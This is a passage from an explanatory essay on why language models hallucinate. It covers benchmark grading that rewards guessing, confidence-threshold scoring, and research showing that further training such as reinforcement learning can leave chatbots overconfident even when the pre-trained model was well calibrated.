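Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined give no credit for that answer, and the tenth gives partial credit. When that answer earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to train models to guess.

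"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling a model how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for wrong answers to match. If the threshold is 90%, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and "I don't know" scores 0. At 80% confidence, a guess scores −1 point on average, so the model should abstain. At 95%, a guess averages 0.5 points. To score well, a model has to use its information about how likely it is to be right. Log loss also rewards using that information during pre-training, but right-or-wrong grading does not.

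### What further training adds

The accuracy of chatbots is weak evidence about what prediction alone produces, because developers also train them in other ways. Besides using people's ratings, developers often train them on mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, which rewards them for giving true answers. Kalai and colleagues note that further training reduces some errors that models copy from their data, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

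Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that its developers trained further to reason at length, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1. Kalai and colleagues take this to show that R1 is the better model for the task. But because R1 had this further training, we can't tell from its success whether a model trained only to predict text would ever count letters correctly.

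The same applies to the most systematic evidence from behaviour. Smolin and Wilder gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including whether to test a patient for kidney disease and whether a player in a game was secretly the werewolf. They used 16 different prompts for each case, asking for probabilities, decisions or bets. For the most capable models, a single number per case, representing the model's degree of belief, was enough to predict its other responses well, which is strong evidence of coherence. But the prompts required models to follow instructions, which they learn to do reliably only in further training, and the study didn't examine their internal states.

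Further training can also hide what a pre-trained model tracked. GPT-4 was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its responses. Nakkiran and colleagues found that many chatbots were overconfident, including on questions that pre-trained models answered with the right degree of confidence. An overconfident chatbot may therefore come from a pre-trained model whose probabilities were accurate.

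Researchers can separate these effects by testing the same model at successive stages of training, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with three versions of Mistral-7B. The first was only pre-trained, and the second was also trained on example responses, still with log loss. Both were fairly well calibrated. The third was then trained on comparisons between better and worse responses, with a different loss, and was significantly miscalibrated.
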